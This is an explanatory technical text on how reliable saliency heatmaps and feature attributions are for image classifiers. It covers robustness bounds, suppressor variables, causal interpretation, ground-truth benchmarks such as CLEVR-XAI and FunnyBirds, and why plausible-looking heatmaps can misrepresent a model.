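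Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a matching result for methods that remove features, including occlusion, RISE and SHAP. Suppose two models return probabilities and agree on all realistic inputs. If removed features are filled in and a share Q of the resulting inputs is realistic, the models' average outputs can differ by at most 2 × (1 − Q). This limit is 0.1 when Q = 0.95, but it rises to 1.8 when Q = 0.1, which is no constraint because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the filled-in values always fit the visible ones, Q is 1 and both models get the same attributions.

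This protection can make heatmaps more sensitive to changes in the image. When a visible feature changes slightly, the realistic values for the missing ones may change a lot. Lin and colleagues' limit on the change in attributions is therefore larger for this kind of removal than for a fixed baseline. For Shapley values and occlusion with a fixed baseline, the limit is

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x′ − x‖

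where d is the number of features and L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. RISE has half this limit. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to lower L, and it made the attributions more stable in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

The limit is often too loose to certify a particular heatmap. For a digit image with 784 pixels, an L of 0.5 and an image change of length 0.1, the limit is 56 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.8. If a heatmap gave one pixel a score of 1 and then gave that score to a different pixel instead, it would change by only 1.41, which is well within the limit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results are conservative.

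### Retraining the network

Networks trained with different random seeds can make similar predictions but have different heatmaps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied networks that predict how authentic people will find AI-generated images. They trained ten versions of each of six architectures and compared their heatmaps for the same images. Heatmaps were usually similar within an architecture, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Heatmaps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted people's ratings equally well.

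The similarity within architectures probably overstates how stable heatmaps would be if the networks were fully retrained. Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only a small final part of each network and left the pretrained layers below it unchanged, so all ten versions used the same visual features.

Summaries over many images may be more stable than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that heatmaps can vary with the training seed, but found that the correlations between models' region scores were highly stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

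Further training can also change heatmaps, and how much depends on the measure used. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares chest X-ray heatmaps from three networks before and after fine-tuning, which adjusted more of each network's layers. It uses 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times, and two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses a more complex weighting of each feature map. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted areas and the correlation between the full heatmaps. Higher values mean less change.

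| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability must name the saliency method. Their table supports naming the measure too, because ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation under both methods.

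These changes are not necessarily errors. Fine-tuning improved the networks' performance, so they may have started using different parts of the X-rays. Networks trained from different seeds may also use different parts from one another. All the networks in these three sets of results are convolutional, so the numbers may not carry over to vision transformers.

### A stable heatmap can still be wrong

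A program that draws the same red circle on every X-ray has a maximum sensitivity of 0, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues point out that any constant heatmap achieves this, so minimizing sensitivity alone would favour useless explanations. They therefore measured it together with infidelity, the squared error in predicting how the output responds to larger changes. These are some of their results on ImageNet photographs, where lower is better for both measures:

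| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input, with SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation, with SmoothGrad | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Square | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues designed Square to minimize infidelity when square patches are removed, so its low infidelity is expected. But it is also the least stable method in the table. The most stable is a smoothed version of Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly change even when random numbers replace the network's weights.

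Moderate smoothing can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity. SmoothGrad halved the sensitivity of gradient times input without increasing its infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that both can improve when the attributions vary much more between nearby images than the model's responses do, because averaging then removes mostly noise. Too much smoothing would make the heatmap nearly constant and hide real differences.

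A faithful heatmap has to change when the model's reasons change, even if the output doesn't. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in their own attacks, the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image, so the fragility is in the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network needs to see how it responds to background noise, while someone studying a disease needs the features the network uses consistently.

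An auditor can often find out whether the network or the saliency method caused a heatmap to change. Suppose two nearly identical X-rays get the same pneumonia score, but the highlight moves from the lung to the hospital's marker. The auditor can cover the marker in both images with the same replacement value. If the score falls only for the X-ray whose marker was highlighted, the network's reasons differ, so the heatmaps should differ too. If the score falls equally for both, at least one heatmap misrepresents how much the network depends on the marker.

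## Does a heatmap identify causes?

Covering the hospital's marker on an X-ray shows whether the marker's pixels affect the model's pneumonia score. It doesn't show what causes pneumonia, or whether an object in front of the scanner would change the score. People speak of causes in all three cases, but each claim needs its own experiment.

### Three causal claims

Suppose a pneumothorax classifier highlights a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the leaked air.

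| Claim | Experiment | For the chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Changing these pixels changes the output | Edit the image and run the network again | Paint over the tube in the image file |
| Changing this object changes the output | Change the scene and take a new image | Lay a tube on the chest of a patient without one and take another X-ray |
| This feature affects the outcome in the world | Change the feature for some people and compare outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial | Assign tubes at random and compare how many lungs recover |

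If the score falls when someone paints over the tube and rises when a tube lies on the chest, both claims about the network are true. But the trial would probably show that tubes help lungs recover, in which case the heatmap would mark a treatment for pneumothorax as positive evidence of it.

Changing an object's pixels in an image can also affect a network's answer differently from changing the object itself. Suppose a network decides whether a room is lit by taking the larger of two signals, one from a lamp and one from its reflection in a window. Blacking out the lamp's pixels doesn't change the answer, because the reflection is still there. Switching off the lamp removes both signals and changes the answer.

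A heatmap can at best support the claim about pixels. Most saliency methods use only the network and pixel values, which don't show how a scene produces an image or how patients become ill. Even the claim about pixels holds only for the kind of change the method measures, such as a tiny increase for the gradient or a black patch for occlusion. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

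### A useful pixel with no link to the disease

A network can need a feature that has no relationship with the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features:

x₁ = z + n
x₂ = n

Here z is the target and n is a disturbance unrelated to it. On an X-ray, z could be disease (1 if present, −1 if absent) and n could be the exposure, which makes the whole image brighter or darker. Then x₁ is the brightness of a patch of lung and x₂ is the brightness of a corner outside the body. If n is 1 or −1 with equal chance, there are four equally common X-rays:

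| Disease, z | Exposure, n | Lung, x₁ | Corner, x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The corner alone doesn't help predict illness, because half the patients are ill whether it is bright or dark. The lung alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, because a lung value of 0 forces a guess. The best model, x₁ − x₂, is always right because it subtracts the exposure and recovers z exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1).

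Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. It improves predictions by removing a disturbance from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to correct the reading. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs.

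A heatmap that highlights the corner is faithful to the model, because brightening the corner by 1 lowers the output by 1. If another hospital crops the corner out of its X-rays, the model will lose its correction for exposure, and the heatmap helps users anticipate this.

The same heatmap misleads anyone looking for signs of disease. A doctor might take a bright corner as evidence against the disease, but the two are unrelated. An auditor might mistake the corner for a shortcut, although the model uses it only to correct the lung reading.

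The example also shows how the three causal claims differ. Editing the corner's pixels changes the output. Changing the exposure shifts the lung and the corner by the same amount, so the output stays the same. Neither change affects whether the patient is ill.

### A formal test for correct attribution

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property:

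feature j gets an attribution that marks it as important ⇒ feature j is statistically associated with the target

The gradient fails because it gives the corner a weight of −1. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the other methods that fail. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also found in experiments that many popular methods performed poorly on data with suppressors.

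Keeping only the highest attributions doesn't solve the problem. If the corner responds half as strongly to exposure, so that x₂ = n/2, the best model becomes x₁ − 2x₂. The corner's gradient is then twice the size of the lung's.

Faithfulness tests don't rule out the suppressor either. Wilming and colleagues simulate removing a feature by setting its weight to 0, then measure the increase in squared error. In the X-ray example, removing the corner leaves an output of z + n, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 1. Removing the lung instead raises it to 2. The test correctly shows that the model depends on both features, but not that both are associated with the disease.

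No method that uses only the model and one image can always satisfy the requirement. Suppose that in a second dataset the two patches vary independently, and the label is positive whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. The model x₁ − x₂ works there too, but now the corner is associated with the label. Without information about the data, a method given the same model and image must return the same heatmap for both datasets, even though the corner is associated with the label only in the second.

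A method called Pattern uses such information. It gives each feature its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. All the averages in the X-ray example are 0, so the covariance is the average product:

- Lung: (2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1)) / 4 = 1
- Corner: (1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1)) / 4 = 0

Pattern correctly gives the suppressor 0. Haufe and colleagues report that two newer versions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend it to non-linear models and satisfy the requirement under stated conditions.

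But Pattern can also highlight a feature the model ignores. If a third patch always equals z and the model gives it a weight of 0, its covariance with the output is still 1. Pattern is therefore suited to finding features related to what the model predicts, and the gradient to finding features the model responds to.

Haufe and colleagues argue that methods without the association property can't reliably help people diagnose models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. This is convincing for discoveries and interventions but goes too far for diagnosing models, since a developer who needs to know whether cropping will break the network should see the corner highlighted. If a hiring model has a weight on sex, a regulator checking it for discrimination also has to find out whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove its influence from another feature.

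The association property is also necessary but not sufficient. The chest tube satisfies it because tubes are common in patients with a pneumothorax, but tubes don't cause the disease.

Advice on how to change a decision needs the strongest assumptions. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. For the patient with a lung value of 0 and a corner value of −1, the nearest input on the boundary between the two diagnoses has both values at −0.5. Following this explanation would mean darkening the lung patch and brightening the corner, which would change the prediction but not the patient's health. According to Haufe and colleagues, earlier research showed that finding the smallest effective action generally requires complete knowledge of the causes behind the data, which observations alone can't provide.

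### Interventional and conditional removal

When SHAP fills in missing features, interventional removal ignores the values of the known ones, while conditional removal uses only inputs that match them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. The features in the suppressor example are not independent, and the model outputs 1 for the ill patient with a lung value of 0 and a corner value of −1.

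| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lung | 0 | 0 |
| Corner | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, knowing the corner always raises the output by 1 and knowing the lung never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for the lung and 1 for the corner patch, which is outside the body.

In the conditional column, each feature gets ½ because neither reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the disease. For the other ill patient, whose values are 2 and 1, interventional SHAP gives (2, −1). Conditional SHAP gives (1, 0) because the lung value alone reveals the disease, so the corner adds no information.

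Neither interventional nor conditional removal reliably gives the suppressor a score of 0. Interventional removal measures how the model responds when someone sets some pixels without changing the others, so it supports a causal claim about pixels. Despite its name, it doesn't involve intervening on the patient. Conditional removal measures how much a feature reveals about the model's output, so it describes an association.

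An auditor looking for a shortcut should generally choose interventional removal, because conditional removal can credit a feature that the model ignores. But interventional removal can create impossible inputs. For example, combining a lung value of 2 with a corner value of −1 gives an output of 3, although the model returns only 1 or −1 on real X-rays.

### Planting the cause

Researchers rarely know which features a network uses on real images, so they have built datasets where they choose the informative features. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared attributions between pairs of models and inputs for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known.

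A feature that perfectly predicts the label may still go unused if another feature predicts it just as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to Yang's benchmark in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They also tested a network trained on a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly matched the label. The network was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so we cannot assume that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background.

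Zhou and colleagues therefore made the original content uninformative before planting anything:

1. Choose photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Randomly reassign the labels, so that the birds no longer predict them.
3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with the new positive label.
4. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new images altered in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: watermarks, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. A network that does not use the artefact would be right only half the time on average, so any network with accuracy near 100% must be using it. About 70 networks were more than 95% accurate on new images.

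For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. Of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of its attribution there on average. A random heatmap would have scored about 40%, because the region covered 40% of the image on average.

The heatmaps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. If the network labels an image negative because the watermark is missing, the heatmap should highlight the place where it would have been. A reader who sees the bird highlighted instead would get the wrong reason for the prediction.

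Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of labels they kept correct. If 70% of labels stay correct, a network using only the bird can be at most 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and nearly 100% with the artefact. Adding the artefact first raises accuracy by 50 percentage points, and adding it after the bird raises it by at least 30, for an average of at least 40. The bird's average is at most 10, so the artefact should get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP's attributions followed this pattern as the share of correct labels changed, but only when the artefact was a watermark.

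Expecting nearly all attribution to fall inside the altered region may be too strict for changes in brightness. A network could detect an unusually bright region by comparing it with its surroundings. The surroundings would then be a suppressor, and a faithful heatmap could highlight them. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise by their shape.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on it. For example, a hospital could add a marker to its own X-rays, train a network that has to use the marker, and check whether the method highlights it.

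### CLEVR-XAI: one image, several questions

Asking a network questions about an image is another way to control which parts of the image are relevant. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". A different question about the same scene can make a different object relevant, so a method can't succeed by always highlighting the centre or the most striking object.

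The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several. Arras and colleagues measured what share of the heatmap's total lay on the relevant object. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | Share on the relevant object |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Excitation Backprop, a version of LRP | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
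| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 |

Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline and 0.27 with a black one. Part of this gap may come from the method's formula, which gives the grey background almost no attribution when the baseline is also grey, regardless of the network.

Arras and colleagues report each method's score at its best settings, which they chose on the same benchmark, so the scores may be higher than a user would get in practice. One of the coauthors, Samek, also helped develop LRP, the method that scored highest.

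The correct heatmap is also somewhat uncertain. The question determines which object matters to the task, but the network may need other objects too, for example to judge whether a sphere is tiny. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on the object in question. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. This supports the benchmark, although the network still has to find the right object before it can report its colour.

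### FunnyBirds: removing a beak from the scene

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what happens when a whole object disappears from the scene, which neither of the benchmarks above does. It uses computer-generated birds from 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Software can draw the same bird from the same angle without its beak, so there is no black patch where the beak was.

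The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Hesse and colleagues also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not new to them. They removed each part in turn, recorded how far the logit of the bird's species fell, and ranked the five parts by these drops. They then ranked the parts by the attribution inside each and compared the two rankings.

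The table gives the average rank correlations, converted from the scores in the paper. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On ResNet-50, none of these methods ranked the parts by importance much better than chance, but some were much better at identifying a set of important parts. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, ResNet-50's prediction stayed the same for 94% of images.

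The comparison assumes that each part acts separately, so it can give a low score to a heatmap that correctly highlights two redundant parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and that cartoon birds don't present all the difficulties of real photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023) argues that its fully synthetic tests let researchers thoroughly examine a method before anyone deploys it.

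A hospital could use a generative model to produce a version of a patient's X-ray without the chest tube. Hesse and colleagues note that filling gaps with such a model reduces the mismatch with training images but doesn't remove it. Tubes and leaked air also often appear together, so when the generator removes the tube, it might also make the lung look healthy.

Suppose the pneumothorax score is 0.9 for the original image and 0.2 for the generated one. The auditor can copy only the tube area from the generated image into the original. If the score is then 0.7, painting out the tube accounts for a fall of 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 depends on other changes that the generator made. Without this check, the auditor might attribute the whole fall of 0.7 to the tube.

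### What makes the heatmap itself change?

Researchers can also use causal methods to study what a heatmap depends on. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) asked whether training settings that change a network's predictions change its heatmaps to a similar extent. They argue that if a heatmap explains a prediction, these settings should affect the heatmap mostly through the prediction.

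The researchers used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks trained on four image datasets. The networks had the same architecture and random seed, but their creators had chosen settings such as the optimiser and the type of activation at random. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of each setting without training thousands of new networks.

For two predictions or two heatmaps a and b, Karimi and colleagues measured the difference as

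difference = 2 − 2 × exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where γ is a positive constant. The result is 0 if a and b are identical and approaches 2 as they move apart. For each image, they compared the effect of a setting on the prediction with its effect on the heatmap. As a reference, they used an "explanation" that simply copied the prediction, for which the two effects have a correlation of 1.

All four methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM) fell well short of this reference. The correlation for the gradient and Integrated Gradients tended to rise with the network's accuracy but remained moderate.

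Karimi and colleagues tested how much of the settings' influence on the heatmap passes through the prediction. They shuffled the predictions and recomputed the heatmaps for the shuffled predictions. If heatmaps depended only on predictions, shuffling should have greatly weakened the correlation. Shuffling had less effect than it did for the reference, and the gap was wider for the more accurate networks. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the settings' influence bypassed the prediction.

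Karimi and colleagues find this concerning because people are more likely to deploy accurate networks. But a faithful heatmap has to change when a training setting changes what the network bases its prediction on, even if the prediction stays the same.

Accurate networks make similar predictions, so differences in how they reach those predictions could account for much of the remaining variation in their heatmaps. The study therefore shows that these heatmaps depend on more than the prediction, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful. Testing faithfulness would require changing the inputs to each network and comparing its responses with its own heatmap, as Hesse and colleagues did by removing parts of the birds in their images.

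## Why can a convincing heatmap be wrong about the model?

A heatmap can outline a bird even when the network has learned nothing about birds. Some saliency methods copy outlines or texture from the photograph, and the way software draws the result can make the attributions look more focused than they are. Someone who checks only whether the heatmap looks right can't tell these effects from real evidence about the network.

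### Edges without any learning

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, and those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. Part of the resemblance comes from convolution, in which a network applies the same few weights at every position of the image.

Suppose each unit multiplies three neighbouring pixels by 2, −3 and 2, adds up the results and turns a negative total into 0. The network's output is the sum of all the units. This is part of a longer row of pixels with an edge in the middle:

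| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Where the brightness is even, every unit is active and each pixel has a gradient of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. But the unit centred on the first bright pixel gets 2 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −3, so it outputs 0. Its weights then add nothing to the gradients of the three pixels it covers, which become −1, 4 and −1. The edge stands out in the heatmap even though the weights are arbitrary.

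Adebayo and colleagues derived this effect for a single layer and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also warn of confirmation bias. A viewer who already knows that the label is "bird" may take a bird's outline in the heatmap as the explanation for the model's prediction.

### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. It does so whichever class the heatmap is supposed to explain.

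Guided Backpropagation can produce a heatmap that looks like the image even when the true gradient is zero. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally common. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active, because only they respond positively to the patch. Suppose also that half the copies of each filter raise the class score and half lower it by the same amount. These copies cancel out in the true gradient. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, so only the copies that raise the score remain. They add up to a multiple of (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is a brighter copy of the original patch.

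Small filters make it easy for a heatmap to copy the input image. Nie and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 filters are enough for a close copy when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels. When every unit was connected to the whole image, 70,000 units produced a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes the heatmap but doesn't make it specific to a class. Trained filters tend to ignore patches without edges or other familiar patterns, so the background fades and the object remains. In a trained VGG-16, a standard image network, the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps were almost the same for different classes. They also hardly changed when random weights replaced the final dense layers, which combine the image features into class scores.

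Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same. The change in the gradient heatmap is weak evidence that it tracks the class, because tiny changes to an image can also alter gradient heatmaps when the label stays the same. The Guided Backpropagation result is more informative, because the heatmap shows almost the same panda for two different predictions.

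### How later layers drop out of the heatmap

A network's last layers distinguish between classes, but some saliency methods lose most of that information as they work back to the pixels. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing scores back. One common rule, used in some versions of LRP, passes back only positive contributions.

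Suppose a late layer has one unit for "cat" and one for "dog". At every layer, each unit passes 60% of its score to the matching unit below and 40% to the other.

| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two explanations are nearly identical. Each step multiplies the scores by a table of non-negative numbers, and Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, many such multiplications leave the scores in nearly the same proportions whatever the starting scores were. The class can then change only the overall scale of the heatmap's values, which normalization removes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

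Of the modified rules Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT and the simplest version of LRP, which equals gradient times input in many networks, clearly avoided the problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too.

The problem is less severe when a network processes each position separately, because the heatmap can still retain rough information about location. This may be why Excitation Backprop, which uses the positive-only rule, still did well on the CLEVR-XAI questions about different objects. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the failure partly because standard test images contain only one class of object, so a heatmap that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

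Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept Guided Backpropagation heatmaps identical even when random weights replaced the early layers. The bug exaggerated the method's failure and may have affected the comparison on bone X-rays. But when Sixt and colleagues ran their own test, randomizing the last layer still didn't change the heatmap.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only rules. In the paper's experiments, this theory predicted the heatmaps' behaviour better than the earlier explanations did.

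### What multiplication, smoothing and colour add

Methods that multiply by the input reproduce parts of the image in the heatmap. This is why the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's upper layers. They say an analyst could mistake such heatmaps for legitimate ones even when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

Smoothing can move the brightest point. Suppose a heatmap has a single pixel of 1.0 on a hospital's marker, surrounded by zeros, and a 3 × 3 block of pixels at 0.3 in the lung. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours lowers the marker to 0.11 but leaves the centre of the lung block at 0.3. If the software then makes everything below half the maximum transparent, the marker disappears. The viewer sees one spot in the lung, although the network hasn't changed.

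Sharp heatmaps can mislead too. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM++, which highlighted the fingers tightly, with Grad-CAM, which covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Grad-CAM was more faithful on all four measures. When only the region highlighted by Grad-CAM++ remained visible, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average. Some of that fall occurred because a smaller region leaves less of the image visible, but the network also relied on parts of the image that Grad-CAM++ did not highlight.

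Asking viewers doesn't establish whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Such ratings measure plausibility, and a clean copy of the photograph could also get a high rating.

### Four cases that look like two

Suppose a pneumonia classifier uses either the lung or a hospital's marker, and the heatmap highlights one of them.

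| | Heatmap highlights the lung | Heatmap highlights the marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the lung** | Faithful and plausible. The viewer is right to be reassured. | Unfaithful and implausible. The viewer blames a sound model. |
| **Model uses the marker** | Unfaithful but plausible. The viewer misses the shortcut. | Faithful but implausible. The viewer finds the shortcut. |

A viewer can see whether a heatmap looks plausible, but not whether the model relies on a shortcut. Visual inspection therefore can't distinguish a sound model from one whose shortcut the heatmap hides, or a real shortcut from an error in the heatmap. The hidden shortcut is the most dangerous case, because nothing in the heatmap prompts anyone to investigate.

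How much a lung highlight should reassure us depends on how often the method would highlight the lung even if the model used the marker. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the model uses the lung. If the method highlights the lung for 90% of models that use it and 20% of models that use the marker, seeing the highlight raises that chance to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If the method highlights the lung for 90% of both kinds of model, the chance stays at 50%, however convincing the picture is. An auditor can estimate these rates by training some networks to use a planted marker and others to use the lung.

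### Scoring a heatmap against an outline

Localization scores replace the viewer's impression with a number. In the pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies on the marked object, and the score is the share of hits. Arras and colleagues use two other measures:

relevance mass accuracy = attribution inside the marked region / total attribution

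relevance rank accuracy = share of the K highest pixels that lie inside the region

Here K is the number of pixels in the region. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and 60 of the 100 highest-valued pixels in the heatmap lie inside it, the rank accuracy is 60%.

All three scores measure plausibility, since they compare the heatmap with an outline that a person drew. None of the formulas uses the network's output, so the same heatmap gets the same score whichever network produced it.

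Classifiers often rely on things outside the object's outline. Arras and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. If a network needs grass to recognise a cow, a faithful heatmap should highlight the grass, which will lower its localization score.

A high score can also be easy to get. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reports these pointing game scores for ResNet-50 on a standard set of photographs. In the difficult images, the objects are small and appear alongside another kind of object.

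| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Always point at the centre | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Gradient | 72.3% | 56.8% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 77.2% | 59.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4% | 82.3% |

Always pointing at the centre of the image does almost as well as the gradient on the full set. Guided Backpropagation beats the gradient on both sets, although it is much less sensitive to the class. On VGG-16, the gradient is slightly ahead. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* also found that blurring gradient and LRP heatmaps slightly improved their scores.

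### Training networks to produce better heatmaps

If people judge a network by its heatmaps, developers can train it to produce more plausible ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats a 2018 warning by Zachary Lipton that optimizing explanations for plausibility may hide how a model decides.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested a milder kind of training in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). It rewards a network when the Grad-CAM heatmap of a flipped or cropped image matches the original image's heatmap after the same flip or crop. The training doesn't use tumour outlines. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that distinguishes three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients.

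| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

IROF, another removal test, divides the image into regions (70 here) and removes them in order of their average attribution. Both localization scores improved, but of the faithfulness scores, insertion got better, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same.

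The results show that the pointing game score can improve by almost nine percentage points without a consistent gain in faithfulness. They don't show that the heatmaps became less faithful, because the changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five groups of patients, and the experiment used only one training seed.

The ordinary network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but only 7% of its heatmaps for these tumours peaked inside the tumour. Yet these heatmaps had the best deletion and IROF scores of the three tumour types, 0.07 and 0.91. The network may rely on surrounding anatomy, since earlier research found that information outside the tumour can predict the tumour type in this dataset. Alternatively, almost any damage to the image may make the network stop predicting "pituitary". The low insertion area of 0.43 fits this explanation,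 and removing regions in random order would help test it.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) controlled the shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by putting pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and making a coloured corner patch, the background or an overall colour tint predict the label. They then compared two ways of steering a network towards the clothing.

One way was to train the network to keep its gradient heatmap on the clothing. This raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The other way was to include training images that showed only the clothing. This second approach improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, which are easy to separate from the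 clothing, and less well for tints.

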